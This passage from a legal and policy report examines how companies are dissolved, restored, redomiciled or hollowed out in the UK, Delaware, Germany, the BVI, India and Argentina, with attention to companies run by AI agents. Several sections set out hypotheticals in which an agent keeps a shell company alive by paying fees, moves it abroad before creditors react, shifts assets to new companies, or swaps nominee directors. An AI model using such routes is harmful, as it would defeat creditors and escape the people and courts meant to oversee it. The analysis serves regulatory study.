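| Dissolved in the US but not wound up | Yes | Only as far as the winding up requires | Its assets and debts stay unsettled |
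| Struck off and dissolved in the UK | No, unless someone restores it | No | The Crown keeps its property |

Companies House's *Incorporated companies in the UK, January to March 2026* (2026) counts 438,990 companies in the course of dissolution at the end of March, about one in twelve on the register. This figure excludes empty companies whose paperwork is up to date, which the official statistics don't count separately.

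### Why nobody closes an empty company

Few people have a financial reason to close a company with no assets. Liquidators normally take their fees from the company's assets, and a US bankruptcy trustee who finds nothing to pay out gets only a small flat fee. A creditor who pays for a court petition is unlikely to recover the cost. The owners are not liable for the company's debts and can abandon it. A memberless company has no owner who might want to close it.

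German courts reject an insolvency application if the debtor's assets probably won't cover the costs of the proceedings, according to the state statistics office Statistisches Amt Mecklenburg-Vorpommern. Courts in Saxony rejected 219 of 975 applications involving businesses in 2025, or 22%, up from 174 of 867 the year before, according to Statistisches Landesamt Sachsen's *Unternehmensinsolvenzen 2025* (2026). In Munich the number of rejections rose from 180 to 240, according to Statistisches Amt München's *Insolvenzverfahren 2024* (2026). These figures leave out companies that everyone had forgotten, because they only count cases in which somebody applied.

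In the UK, strike-off has largely replaced liquidation for small companies. Companies House's *Companies register activities April 2024 to March 2025* lists 39,841 liquidations and other insolvency proceedings for that year, about one for every 18 of the roughly 727,000 companies dissolved. Court-ordered (compulsory) liquidations are rarer still. *Company Insolvency Statistics July 2026* (Bendle, 2026) counts 1,931 company insolvencies in England and Wales that month, of which 288 were compulsory.

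Most British companies disappear without a liquidator examining them. This is sensible if they have nothing worth finding, though strike-off doesn't require anyone to check. Since 2021 the Insolvency Service has been able to investigate the directors of a dissolved company without restoring it to the register first. But an AI-run company might have no director to investigate, or only one who knew nothing about the business.

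### Who gets property that nobody collected?

The property that passes to the Crown when a British company dissolves is called *bona vacantia*, meaning ownerless goods. The government's guide *Claiming money or property from a dissolved company* gives land, mortgages, shares, trademarks and patents as examples. The Crown does not take over the company's debts. According to *Recovering assets of a dissolved company*, a guide for businesses in Northern Ireland, the Crown normally either disclaims an asset or sells it for its full market value, and the proceeds go to the exchequer.

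A creditor can't claim payment directly from the Crown and must first have the company restored to the register. Former shareholders can apply for a discretionary grant.

Section 1034 of the Companies Act 2006, *Effect of restoration to the register where property has vested*, lets the Crown sell a dissolved company's property without waiting to see whether anyone will have the company restored to the register. According to the text on Better Regulation, a legal information service, the sale stands if the company is restored, but the Crown must pay the company what it received.

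Suppose the Crown sells an AI-run company's trademark for £8,000, and a supplier who is owed £20,000 then has the company restored to the register. The buyer keeps the trademark, even if it is now worth £30,000, and the company gets about £8,000 towards its debts.

The Crown would find cryptocurrency harder to collect because, like a liquidator, it would need the private key. An agent that held the only key could keep spending the coins, and the Crown might never learn that they existed.

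The Isle of Man Government's *Property of Dissolved Companies* explains that when a dissolved Manx company owns property outside the island, the Treasury's right to it depends on the law of the place where it is. An AI-run company might rent a server in one country, register its domain name in another and keep its savings in a wallet with no obvious location. More than one government could claim the savings, or none might.

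### Claims that arrive years later

People may not learn that a company harmed them until long after it has closed. They can sue a dissolved Delaware corporation during its three-year winding-up period, and according to Justia's *Continuation of corporation after dissolution* (2024), a case begun within that time can continue until it is finished. The deadline can be strict. Stigi and Hill describe how Akrout sued one day after the three years ended, and the court found the claims against the dissolved company "indisputably untimely".

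A claimant who misses the deadline may still be able to sue if the company left property behind. The leading case is the Delaware Supreme Court's 2013 decision on Krafft-Murphy, the plastering company that had installed asbestos. When it dissolved, it set nothing aside for future claimants, and its only assets were liability insurance policies that had not paid out in full. In 2010 it began asking courts to dismiss claims filed more than ten years after its dissolution.

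The Court of Chancery sided with the company, reading the dissolution statutes as ending all liability after ten years. On that reading, the insurers would never have to pay on the later claims, so the policies were worthless for those claims and a receiver would have nothing to manage.

The Supreme Court reversed. It held that the statutes set out how directors should plan for future claims, and that they protect directors and shareholders who follow the procedure, but do not cancel the claims. Because the company could still be liable, the policies could still pay out and so counted as property. A court can appoint a receiver at any time to deal with such property.

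The outcome depends on whether the company has anything left. In 2008 the Delaware Court of Chancery refused to appoint a receiver for a dissolved Dow Chemical company and wrote that nobody could bring new suits after three years. Since Krafft-Murphy, that statement is too broad for a company that still has insurance.

Insurance could be very important to someone harmed by an AI-run company, because an insurer has staff, money and a lasting interest in the case even when the company has no people. If a dissolved company had no insurance or other assets, the person would gain very little by winning the right to sue it.

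### Bringing a company back

| Place | Time limit | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | Six years from dissolution; no limit for personal injury claims | Registrar or court |
| British Virgin Islands | Five years from dissolution | Registrar or court |
| India | 20 years from the strike-off notice | Company law tribunal |
| Delaware corporation (receiver only) | None, if property remains | Court of Chancery |

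In the UK, only a former director or member can use the cheaper process of restoring a company through the registrar, and only if the registrar struck it off while it was still in business. Creditors have to go to court. Companies House recorded 1,642 restorations from April to June 2026, about one for every 95 companies struck off. The ratio is rough because most of the restored companies had probably left the register earlier, but restoration is clearly rare.

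The figure for India's time limit comes from Patron Accounting, a firm that sells restoration services. Recent cases show companies being restored many years after they were struck off. TaxGuru's *NCLT Restores Company* (2026) reports that the tribunal restored Mandovi Marine, struck off in 2018, because it owned valuable land or buildings. TaxGuru's *NCLT Restores Struck-Off Company as Evidence Showed It Was Carrying on Business* (2026) covers a company that had been off the register since July 2011.

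A long time limit for restoring a dissolved company helps owners and creditors who find out late. But people who buy the company's property, or deal with its former agent, may have to wait many years to be sure that it won't be restored.

### Germany deletes companies without assets

Germany, the British Virgin Islands (BVI) and India have all tried to clear inactive companies off their registers, using different tests. Germany's test is whether the company has assets. A GmbH normally goes through dissolution, liquidation and deletion. IHK Hannover's *Auflösung, Liquidation und Löschung einer GmbH*, a leaflet from a chamber of commerce, explains that a company without assets skips liquidation because it would be pointless. The authorities can start deletion themselves, or the tax office or a professional body can request it.

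The tax office is a good choice because it sees unpaid taxes and missing returns, and may know that a company has no assets before anyone else. If property turns up after the deletion, an interested person can ask the court to appoint a liquidator for it, which is simpler than restoring the company.

German legislators also worried about owners who deliberately left companies without directors. The government's bill, *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Modernisierung des GmbH-Rechts und zur Bekämpfung von Missbräuchen* (Bundestag, 2007), lists fighting abuses at the end of a GmbH's life among its aims. Under the reform that followed, if a GmbH has no director, its shareholders are responsible for receiving its legal papers and, in most cases, for filing for insolvency. This would help with an AI-run company that had human shareholders, but much less with one whose only shareholder was another company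 run by the same agent.

### The British Virgin Islands ended a seven-year limbo

The British Virgin Islands (BVI) is a Caribbean territory where people from around the world register companies. Under its old rules, a company that did not pay its annual fee was struck off the register five months after the due date, according to JD Supra's *Restoration of BVI companies struck off*. It still existed for another seven years, and could return to good standing by paying the overdue fees and penalties. It was then dissolved, but Carey Olsen's *Amendments to the BVI Business Companies Act* (2023) explains that a court could restore it for ten more years. A company could therefore come back almost 17 years after it was struck off.

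Since 1 January 2023, a struck-off company has dissolved on the day the registrar publishes the notice (Conyers, *Striking Off and Dissolution of Companies*, 2022), and it can be restored within five years. Companies struck off under the old system were dissolved after 30 June 2023, and the Crown took their assets.

The registrar can now restore a company without a court order, but only if a licensed firm agrees to serve as its registered agent. The company must also bring its records up to date, pay what it owes and show that it was operating, and the registrar must find the restoration fair and reasonable. An AI agent could prepare the records and pay the fees, but it would still need to persuade a licensed firm to take the company on.

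Walkers' *BVI Business Companies Amendment Act 2022 Summary of Key Changes* (2022) attributes the reform to the need to keep up with international standards in financial services. Some of that pressure comes from reviews by the Global Forum on Transparency and Exchange of Information for Tax Purposes, an international body hosted by the OECD. The reviews examine whether tax authorities can find out who owns a company and see its accounts, which is harder when a company still exists but has stopped updating its records. The Forum can recommend changes to the law, but it doesn't remove companies from the register.

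The number of active companies on the BVI register fell from 362,165 in the first quarter of 2026 (BVI Finance, *BVI financial services sector records strongest first quarter since 2022*, 2026) to 354,015 at the end of June (BVI Financial Services Commission, *Statistical Bulletin Q2 2026*, 2026). Another 7,309 companies were incorporated in between, so if both totals count the same kind of company, about 15,500 left the register. They could have been struck off or liquidated, or could have moved abroad, so the fall doesn't show how well the reform is working.

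### India's removals came in waves

In India, registrars can strike off a company that has done no business for two financial years in a row and has not applied for dormant status. The government has used this power in special drives, beginning with a very large one in 2017.

Taxscan's *4,32,796 Companies struck off down during last 5 years* gives the minister's figures for the first five years, and TaxGuru (2025) reproduces a later reply to parliament.

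| Financial year | Earlier figures | Later figures |
|---|---|---|
| 2017–18 | 226,166 | – |
| 2018–19 | 112,797 | – |
| 2019–20 | 43,912 | – |
| 2020–21 | None | – |
| 2021–22 | 49,921 | 62,275 |
| 2022–23 | – | 82,125 |
| 2023–24 | – | 16,465 |
| 2024–25 | – | 15,837 |

The two sets of figures differ for 2021–22, probably because the earlier set counts only companies removed in the government's drives, while the later one also includes companies that asked to be removed. Outlook Business' *Over 4.32 lakh non-operational firms struck off under special drives* supports this by quoting the finance minister, who attributes the whole earlier total to the drives. The difference in coverage would also explain why the earlier set shows no removals in 2020–21, while Udayavani's *Nearly 12,900 companies struck off in 2020-21* (2021) reports 12,889.

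The last drive was in 2022–23, and removals then fell by 80%. According to TaxGuru, all 16,798 removals in 2024 were voluntary. Drives can clear a backlog, but abandoned companies pile up again between them. The UK's registrar instead removes such companies continuously.

It is harder to say whether India's drives stopped people from misusing companies. In December 2025 a member of parliament asked what the government was doing to prevent shell companies from reappearing under new names. The ministry cited companies' ordinary duties to keep audited accounts and file returns, and gave no figures on how many had reappeared.

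### How people have abused empty companies

The best evidence of abuse comes from India's first drive. In November 2016 the government withdrew the country's highest-value banknotes, so people with undeclared cash had to deposit it or lose it. Some of that cash seems to have gone through companies that had barely any money before.

The Hindu reported a government statement, based on information from 56 banks, that 35,000 companies with 58,000 accounts deposited and withdrew more than 170 billion rupees (roughly $2.6 billion at the time) after the notes were taken out of circulation. One company that started with a negative balance moved almost 25 billion rupees.

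Many of the accounts were later emptied again. Udayavani's *5,800 shell cos under govt glare over deposits post note ban* describes 429 companies at one bank that started with nothing, together moved more than 110 million rupees, and finished with 42,000. Some companies kept making deposits and withdrawals after they were struck off. Removing a company from the register evidently did not close its bank account, and the government had to order restrictions on the accounts separately.

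Estimates of the total deposited differ. Swarajya's *Rs 24,000 crore deposited by 73,000 deregistered companies post demonetization*, which relies on a Times of India report, puts it at 240 billion rupees across 73,000 companies. These are government figures on suspicious transactions, not convictions, and some of the deposits may have been legitimate. But ordinary trade does not easily explain accounts that filled up, emptied and then went unused again.

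An inactive company is useful because it already has a legal name and a bank account, and nobody is watching it. The Indian government had the power to disqualify the directors of companies that had not filed for three years, but that threat would not work against a company with no human director.

### What AI agents could change

Official statistics don't show how many companies AI agents have formed, so any account of their effect on the register is mostly a forecast. There is some evidence on how cheap formation affects the number of empty companies, why people abandon companies, and what happens to a company if its fees keep being paid.

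Evidence from Britain suggests that people who want inactive companies pay attention to the price of registering them. Your Company Formations (2026), a British firm that registers companies for customers, reports that 1,579 dormant companies were registered in January 2026, up from 591 a year earlier. The government doubled the registration fee on 1 February. In February and March, registrations fell to about half the previous year's level. That drop cancelled out roughly 70% of January's increase, so most of the additional January registrants had apparently just registered early to avoid the higher fee.

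An agent could fill in the forms for a thousand companies almost as easily as for one, but it would still have to pay the fee for each. At £100 each, a thousand British companies would cost £100,000. That would put off most people experimenting with agents, though perhaps not a fraudster who expected to make more than that.

If agents formed an extra 100,000 British companies a year and their owners abandoned all of them, compulsory strike-offs would rise by about 30% from an estimated 340,000 or so a year. Companies House could probably cope, since the process is mainly standard letters and notices, but it would have much more trouble if the 100,000 companies were never abandoned.

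Empty companies now seem to leave the register mainly because people give up on them and stop filing, although the evidence for this is indirect. An AI agent wouldn't lose interest, so it could keep filing. Even a simple program could do much of what is needed to keep a company registered by making scheduled payments.

Suppose a founder leaves $5,000 in a Delaware LLC's account and forgets about it. The state's annual tax is $400, and a registered agent might charge another $100. The money would keep the company in good standing for ten years, and the company could then stay on the register for up to three more before Delaware cancelled it for not paying. With no payments at all, it would have lasted about three years.

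This is a forecast about behaviour, but the arithmetic behind it is simple. A registry that relies on fees would not notice a problem. The BVI registry received 137,205 annual fee submissions in the second quarter of 2026, and each one showed that a fee had come in, but not whether any human still wanted the company.

Some things would limit the effect. Hosting and computing power would probably cost the agent far more than the company's fees, and many agents would therefore stop running before those fees went unpaid. Banks may ask for a human contact and freeze the account if no one replies. In the UK, the company's directors would also have to pass identity checks. BVI companies now file information about their owners too, and the registry received 168,971 of these filings in the last quarter of 2025. A hired nominee might satisfy either the UK or the BVI requirement.

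The German and Indian tests would work better against software that pays its fees on time, because they depend on a company's assets or its business, but neither is hard to get around. A company that keeps enough money for its fees has some assets, and two companies run by the same agent could sell each other services to look active. The tax authority would be best placed to notice, since it could compare the two sets of accounts.

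Most of these companies would probably do no harm beyond cluttering the register. The more serious risk is that someone might later use them for fraud. A company with ten years of punctual filings looks more trustworthy to a bank or supplier than one formed last week, so a fraudster might pay well for it.

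## Can a company avoid being ended by moving abroad or passing its business to another company?

A company can escape some of the procedures for ending it by moving its registration to another country, but its debts go with it and courts can still reach any assets it leaves behind. It is cheaper to pass the business to a new company and leave the debts with the old one. Courts can often undo such a transfer, but some of the rules against these transfers work only if a human is involved.

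### Why the place of registration matters

In general, the law of the place where a company is registered determines who may control it, what it must disclose and how it can dissolve. US courts have held that one state cannot dissolve another state's corporation. LoPucki argues that these rules make it nearly impossible for any one government to control companies run by software, because they can register elsewhere and keep the same customers.

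LoPucki also thinks governments have little reason to try. Registrations bring in money, and a government that tightened its rules would lose registrations to places that did not. The Delaware Division of Corporations reported revenue of $2.05 billion for the 2025 financial year in its *2025 Annual Report*. If LoPucki is right, a ban on companies controlled by software would work only once nearly every jurisdiction had adopted it.

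LoPucki accepts that a government can seize assets and restrict business within its own borders. Some European countries also apply the "real seat" doctrine, under which a business run from within a country must register there. He doubts that such rules achieve much, partly because EU law limits them. In *Centros* (1999), the EU's highest court ruled that Denmark could not refuse to register a branch of a British company that planned to do all its business in Denmark.

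A court's power over local assets matters more when the aim is to pay creditors. An English court can wind up a foreign company that has a sufficient connection with England, and a US bankruptcy court can generally liquidate one that has property in the United States. The company stays on its home register but may have no assets left.

### How a company moves its registration

LoPucki describes four ways for a company to move to a new jurisdiction. It can sell its assets to a new company there and then dissolve, merge into a company there, or convert directly into a company of that jurisdiction. Delaware and Nevada also let a foreign company register with them while keeping its original registration, so it can leave quickly if its first home becomes hostile. Six of the eight jurisdictions outside the US that he surveyed in 2018 allowed companies both to move in and to move out by at least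 one method. China and Japan allowed neither.

Under the Delaware Code, an LLC that moves abroad remains the same legal entity. It does not have to wind up, and it keeps its property and its debts. It has to do three things in Delaware:

1. Approve the move in the way its operating agreement provides.
2. Pay the full annual tax for the year, which is $400.
3. File a certificate of transfer that names the destination, for $220 in fees.

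Leaving Delaware therefore costs $620 if the LLC owes nothing for earlier years, plus the destination's fees. For up to $2,500 more, Delaware will process the filing within an hour, so the company could leave before its creditors found out.

An LLC that moves abroad from Delaware must agree that people can still sue it there over obligations from its time in the state, by serving the court papers on the Secretary of State. But unless the LLC also kept its Delaware registration, the attorney general would no longer have a certificate of formation to ask the court to cancel. The authorities in its new home would have to end it under their own rules.

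### What can stop a move

Unpaid tax blocks the certificate of transfer, but an agent with money can pay it. Getting the move approved could be harder. If the agreement doesn't cover approval, members who hold more than half of the interest in profits must approve the move, and a memberless company has no members to do so. A founder could avoid this by writing an agreement that lets the program decide. The agreement can also forbid moving.

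Delaware does not require an LLC to notify its creditors before it moves abroad, and a pending lawsuit does not by itself prevent the move. A creditor could ask a court for an injunction, and a bankruptcy trustee could take away the agent's authority to file for the move, but both depend on someone acting before the company leaves.

The EU protects creditors better. Under a 2019 directive, when a company converts into one from another member state, creditors who are dissatisfied with the protection offered to them have three months to ask for more, such as a guarantee. The authorities in the country the company is leaving must also refuse permission for the move if they find that its purpose is fraudulent or abusive.

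The country a company wants to move to can also refuse it. The UK government's *Open for business* (2026) proposes a procedure that would let foreign companies move to the UK, but not if they are insolvent, being wound up or subject to asset freezes. Companies that moved would have to follow the ordinary rules for British companies, including the requirement for a human director. According to HSF Kramer's *Consultation on UK corporate re-domiciliation regime*, lawsuits already under way against a company would continue after it moved.

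The proposal would leave the protection of creditors to the country the company was leaving. If a company were leaving Delaware, its creditors would keep their claims but would have no right to object to the move in either place. Their main protection would be the requirement that the company be solvent. The consultation closed in June 2026, and Parliament must pass legislation before the procedure can begin.

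The UK's proposed re-domiciliation procedure would let foreign companies move in but would not let British companies leave. The law firm Weil describes this as a deliberate choice in *You're welcome to join but you can't leave*. The UK government's *Corporate re-domiciliation analytical paper* says that Australia, Singapore and Hong Kong also accept arrivals only. The restriction makes it harder to escape the UK registrar, but a British company can still sell its business to a foreign one. LoPucki's survey also listed mergers with European companies as a way out, but that route closed at the end of 2020, after Brexit.

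### Do states compete for these companies?

LoPucki expects competition for company registrations to keep weakening the rules. Blaszczyk, in *Decentralized Autonomous Organizations and Regulatory Competition*, disagrees. He finds that the special types of LLC that Wyoming, Tennessee and Vermont created to attract DAOs have stricter rules than the ordinary LLC. Wyoming's, for example, dissolves if it is no longer under human control. An ordinary LLC gives founders almost complete freedom, including, on Bayern's reading, the freedom to have no members. Blaszczyk therefore sees little reason for founders to choose the special types.

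He adds that some DAOs would rather not register anywhere because they think the law can't reach them. MakerDAO, which runs a large stablecoin, answered a patent lawsuit with a letter saying it could not respond to American court proceedings.

The few registration figures mostly support Blaszczyk. About 500 DAOs had registered in Wyoming by October 2022, according to The Race to the Bottom's *Driving Innovation* (2022). By comparison, Delaware formed nearly 600 ordinary LLCs on an average day in 2023. Kramer Levin's *The Rise and Recognition of the DAO* found that fewer than five DAOs had registered in Tennessee by July 2022, and that none of the best-known DAOs had registered in Wyoming.

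But DAOs are rare, so the comparison with all LLCs is a little unfair to Wyoming. The law firm Kramer Levin put the number of known active DAOs at nearly 5,000, so Wyoming could have attracted up to a tenth of them. The share could also be far smaller, because nobody could tell how many of the registered companies were active DAOs. Blaszczyk himself says the question needs a quantitative study.

Wyoming has done much better at attracting companies in general. Wolters Kluwer (2026), which sells company registration services, reports that new business registrations there rose by 41.8% in 2025, the fastest growth among 47 states. In *With sharp rise in incorporations, Wyoming cements reputation as US secrecy haven*, the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists links the state's appeal to its strong financial privacy laws and reports that 40% of its LLC incorporations list addresses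 in just two buildings in the town of Sheridan. This fits LoPucki's account, in which secrecy is one of the things states sell.

Despite competition, Wyoming has added reasons to close companies. In 2025 it allowed administrative dissolution of companies that give false information to their registered agents or that certain foreign adversaries own or control, according to Wolters Kluwer. Registrations still grew quickly that year.

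Many founders may not compare states before incorporating. Verstein (2025) finds in *The Corporate Census*, a database of almost all US company formations, that Delaware is not among the top five states for incorporations. But an AI agent has no home state, so it might compare more options than the owner of a local business would.

Blaszczyk's argument is a good reason to doubt that special DAO laws will set off a new race between states, but it does little to answer LoPucki's broader worry. If the ordinary LLC is already as permissive as a founder could want, AI-run companies don't need states to compete. Delaware had 1,653,329 registered LLCs at the end of 2025, so its rules on ending them matter much more than those for a few hundred DAOs.

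### Passing the business to a new company

LoPucki's first method, selling the assets to a new company and dissolving the old one, works between almost any two jurisdictions and may leave no public record. Ordinary businesses often find it expensive because they have to redraw contracts and may owe tax on the sale. An AI agent might only need to copy its software, transfer its cryptocurrency and point its domain name to a new server. A new Delaware LLC costs $110 to form, compared with $620 to move an existing one abroad.

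A company that sells its business for a fair price can use the money to pay its debts. The problem arises when the new company pays little or nothing.

The main remedy is **reversing the transfer**. A US bankruptcy trustee can reverse a transfer made in the two years before the bankruptcy if the company intended to cheat creditors, or if it was insolvent and received less than reasonably equivalent value. State law often extends the period to four years. English law also has a two-year period for transfers made at too low a price. If the purpose was to put assets beyond creditors' reach, section 423 of the Insolvency Act lets the victims apply to court even if the company never enters insolvency proceedings.

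Intent is harder to prove than a low price, but US courts often infer it from circumstances, such as a company giving away nearly all its assets just after being sued.

Suppose an insolvent LLC gives $50,000 to a new company that the same agent runs, and the new company pays a hosting company $30,000 for computing at normal prices. The trustee can win a judgment against the new company for the full $50,000 but will find only $20,000 there. The hosting company can keep its $30,000 if it acted in good faith. If the agent passed the $20,000 to a third company, the trustee could pursue that one too, but each further transfer would add delay and legal costs.

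These rules work poorly for copied software, because the old company still has the original. If the old company owned the copyright, its liquidator could sue the new company for using the code without permission. If the agent ran on an open model with a few pages of instructions, there might be little to recover.

**Successor liability** makes the new company pay the old one's debts. In the US, a company that buys another's assets normally does not take on its debts unless it agreed to, the sale was in substance a merger, the buyer is a mere continuation of the seller, or the sale was a fraud to escape the debts. Courts often decide whether one company continues another by looking for the same owners and directors. Two memberless companies have neither, so a creditor would have to persuade the court that sharing an agent, customers and a website is enough.

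English law has no general rule that a company taking over a business also takes on its debts, although courts can occasionally disregard a company's separate legal status when someone uses it to evade an existing obligation. Under the German Commercial Code, a buyer that carries on a business under the same trade name is generally liable for its earlier debts, unless the buyer and seller agree otherwise and either register and publish that agreement or tell the creditor about it. This rule would apply even if no humans were involved, but an agent could avoid it by choosing a new name.

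**Name rules and director bans** are aimed at people. In Britain, anyone who was a director of a company in the year before it went into insolvent liquidation is barred for five years from helping to run another company with the same or a similar name, unless an exception applies or a court allows it. Breaking the rule is a crime and can make the person liable for the new company's debts. The rule doesn't apply if the old company was only struck off. Courts can also ban unfit directors for two to 15 years. An agent could replace a banned nominal director with another one.

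| Rule | What a court looks for | Does it depend on a human? |
|---|---|---|
| Reversal because of a low price | An insolvent company received too little | No |
| Reversal because of intent | A purpose of defeating creditors | Not necessarily, but a court may have to infer the purpose from an agent's conduct |
| US successor liability | A merger in substance, a continuation or a fraud | Partly, because courts often look for shared owners and directors |
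| German trade-name rule | The same business under the same name | No |
| UK limit on re-using a name | A former director involved in the new company | Yes, in practice |
| UK director ban | Unfit conduct by a director | Yes, in practice |

### When do other countries recognise a winding up?

A liquidator usually needs a foreign court's help to deal with a company's assets abroad. The United Nations Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL) published a model law on how courts should give this help in 1997, and around 60 countries have adopted versions of it. The US version is Chapter 15 of the Bankruptcy Code, which the liquidators of Cryptopia, a cryptocurrency exchange, used to protect its data in Arizona. EU countries other than Denmark recognise each other's insolvency proceedings automatically.

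Under Chapter 15, the liquidator gives a US bankruptcy court evidence of the foreign proceeding and of their appointment. The court decides where the company's "centre of main interests" is, presuming it to be the place of registration unless the evidence shows otherwise. If the foreign proceeding is in that country, recognition automatically stops creditors from seizing the company's US assets and prevents unauthorised transfers. If the company has only a place of business in the country of the proceeding, the court can choose what help to give. If it has neither there, the court refuses recognition.

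This test could be a serious problem for an AI-run company whose only tie to its home country is its registration. In 2007 a New York bankruptcy court refused to recognise the Cayman Islands liquidations of two Bear Stearns hedge funds, although nobody objected. The funds had no employees or managers in Cayman, and their business was in New York.

A later decision offers a way around this. In 2013 a federal appeals court in New York recognised the British Virgin Islands liquidation of Fairfield Sentry, an investment fund that had passed money to the fraudster Bernard Madoff. The court considered where the fund's main interests were when the liquidators applied for recognition, and held that the liquidators' own work could count in deciding this. For a company with no humans, the liquidator's office might be the best evidence of its location. UNCITRAL's guidance instead recommends using the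 date when the foreign proceeding began, which would exclude the liquidator's work.

The model law covers insolvency proceedings under a court's supervision, but courts disagree about whether it covers solvent companies. In 2009 a bankruptcy court in Nevada recognised the voluntary winding up of Betcorp, a solvent Australian company. In 2020 the English High Court withdrew recognition from the winding up of a solvent Bermudan fund, Sturgeon Central Asia Balanced Fund. A foreign order against a solvent AI-run company that cheats its customers, the kind of company governments most want to close, might therefore have no effect on its assets in England.

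A regulator's receivership can fail for a similar reason. In 2010 the English Court of Appeal refused to recognise the receiver whom a US court had appointed over Stanford International Bank at the US securities regulator's request, because the receivership did not arise under insolvency law. It recognised the bank's Antiguan liquidators. After a strike-off, a foreign court has no proceeding or liquidator to recognise.

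Some countries have not adopted the model law and apply their own tests. If a foreign liquidation does not meet them, the liquidator may have to start a separate local case, and a creditor may have to pay for it. An agent could take this into account when choosing where to keep its assets.

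## How do laws and proposals for automated companies say they should end?

Lawmakers who write rules for automated companies have mostly added new reasons for closing one. They have done much less to decide who should carry out the closing, and usually leave it to the company's own managers or owners. If the manager is an AI agent, it could end up in charge of its own shutdown.

### Wyoming's one-year rule

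Since 2021, Wyoming has let a DAO register as a special kind of LLC. It can dissolve in ordinary ways, such as by a majority vote of its members or at the end of a fixed term. Its smart contracts, the blockchain programs that run it, can also specify events that dissolve it. The secretary of state can order dissolution if the DAO no longer has a lawful purpose. Blaszczyk noted that a Wyoming DAO also dissolves if humans no longer control it.

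The most unusual ground for dissolution is inactivity. A Wyoming DAO dissolves if it goes a year without approving any proposal or taking any action. This suits a DAO whose members have stopped participating, because nobody has to vote to dissolve it. The rule would do little to end a company run by a working AI agent, which acts all the time, and even one automatic payment a year might count as an action. It mainly affects companies whose software has stopped, which Wyoming would eventually dissolve anyway for not filing annual reports.

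Outsiders would also struggle to apply the rule, because they can't easily tell which registered DAOs are still active. A dissolved DAO is supposed to file a statement of intent to dissolve, but a DAO with nobody left won't file one. The human-control rule has the same weakness, since the register doesn't show who controls a DAO from day to day.

Malta regulates the software. Under a 2018 law, developers of blockchain systems can apply for a state certificate if they name a technical administrator who can step in when the system causes serious losses or breaks the law. That person would be very useful to a liquidator. But certification is voluntary, and a company that lost its certificate would still exist.

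### Argentina's bill

Argentina's present law does not allow a company without people, either humans or legal entities represented by humans, according to the business newspaper El Cronista. On 28 May 2026 the Justice Ministry signed a draft, Poder Ejecutivo Nacional's *Ley General de Sociedades*, and the next day Javier Milei's government sent Congress a bill to replace the whole companies law. Federico Sturzenegger, the minister for deregulation, is the bill's main promoter.

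Article 14 of the draft creates the automated company. Any type of company qualifies if it does business through autonomous algorithms or AI agents and needs no employees or other human staff for its ordinary operation. It must declare this in its articles and put the word *Automatizada* in its name. If its systems harm someone, the company pays out of its own assets.

The label would warn customers and creditors, which the UK and Delaware registers don't do. But article 14 sets no penalty for leaving it out and contains nothing about closing, so an automated company would end under the same rules as any other company.

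Article 12 is a general rule that would help anyone trying to close such a company. It requires a company with no physical office to register an electronic address, and any notice sent there is valid and binds the company. A creditor could therefore deliver court papers without finding a building or a person, although the agent might be the only one to read them.

### Could an AI agent sit on the board?

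Much of the press coverage described companies with no humans, as in Perfil's *El Senado debate la nueva ley que permitirá crear empresas sin humanos* (2026). iProfesional's *El Gobierno propone empresas sin empleados que podrán operar con inteligencia artificial* reports that, according to researchers at the University of Buenos Aires, the text sent to the Senate would even have allowed boards made up of AI agents.

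By contrast, article 88 of the draft puts one or more "human or legal persons" in charge of a company, and an AI agent is neither. A company can hold the post, but article 92 then requires it to appoint one human to do the job permanently and makes it responsible for what that human does. A company with a single administrator and no supervisory body must also name at least one substitute.

The text could have changed in the day between the draft and the bill. The researchers may also have read article 88 as a rule that founders can opt out of. Under article 2, a company's articles can replace any of the law's rules that are not mandatory, and courts must treat a rule as a default if it is unclear whether it is mandatory. Under article 248, the general rules, including article 88, apply to the simplified company (SAS), a flexible type of company, only where the owners have not agreed otherwise.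 A founder could therefore argue that an SAS may hand its administration to software.

I would not expect that argument to win easily.

Article 102 treats the administrators and the AI as separate, and article 257 implies that an SAS's legal representatives are human, so the draft's wording probably requires a human to hold the post.

That person might not have to do much, though. Article 102 lets administrators use AI to run operations and make decisions. As long as they configure and supervise the system, they can lawfully let an agent decide everything, although they stay liable. A Swiss court, by contrast, might treat the same arrangement as unlawful delegation. Argentine administrators would be liable only if they were at fault, and an SAS's articles could release them from some of their duties to the company.

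The draft is stricter with nominal owners. Article 20 bans people from lending their names to a company as owners, and article 21 makes anyone who does so liable without limit if the company cannot pay. A creditor who found such a person could sue them.

### What would end an Argentine company

The events that dissolve a company under Article 153 include a decision by the owners, bankruptcy, and any condition or other cause that the founders wrote into the company's articles. A founder could therefore provide that the company ends if it goes thirty days without a human administrator.

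A company also dissolves when its term runs out. Under article 10, a company's articles must state how long it will last, and only companies that offer shares to the public can choose an indefinite term. The same article lets founders provide for automatic renewal, so most founders who wanted to avoid the deadline could do so with one sentence. Without automatic renewal, the deadline could have been a strong safeguard, because the owners of an AI-run company would have had to decide to continue it.

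The two grounds most relevant to an abandoned company concern paralysis and money:

- The company's governing bodies are repeatedly and persistently paralysed, this threatens its operation, and a judge or arbitrator cannot fix the problem within a year of its coming to light.
- The company has used up the resources meant to sustain it, and nobody carries out a decision or remedy to repair or conclude the situation within six months.

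The paralysis test suits owners who have quarrelled and can no longer hold a meeting. A company run by a single agent would not be paralysed in this way, even if the agent ran it badly or dishonestly. The money test is better, since even an efficient agent can run out of funds. But an agent could borrow a little or start a new line of business every few months and claim to be fixing the problem.

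Under Article 155, any doubt about whether a ground for dissolution exists counts in favour of the company's survival, which would help an automated company. The rule protects the employees and owners of ordinary businesses from hasty closure. An automated company has no employees and may have no human owner who depends on it, so the reason for the rule is much weaker.

Article 153 does not list the loss of the last owner as a reason for ending a company. Article 1 defines a company as one or more persons who contribute to a business, so a company with no owner may be impossible. But article 145 lets a company's articles allow owners to leave without giving a reason if they give up the value of their share. A sole owner might try to use this to carry out the withdrawal in Bayern's technique. A court could call the exit abusive, but article 153 sets no deadline like Iowa's ninety days.

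### An example: no money and an AI administrator

Suppose the final law did allow an AI agent to be a company's only administrator. The company runs out of money on 1 March 2028, its hosting bill goes unpaid, and the agent stops. The company's only owner is another company that the same agent ran.

| Date | What the draft provides | Who has to act |
|---|---|---|
| 1 September 2028 | The company dissolves after six months without a remedy | Nobody, but someone must register the dissolution before it affects outsiders |
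| 1 October 2028 | The owners' thirty days to name a liquidator run out | The owners |
| After 1 October 2028 | A judge can appoint a liquidator | An owner who asks |
| 1 March 2029 | A year of paralysis offers another ground, if anyone disputes the earlier one | Nobody, with the same need to register |
| 2037 at the earliest | The registry can remove the company for inactivity | The registry |

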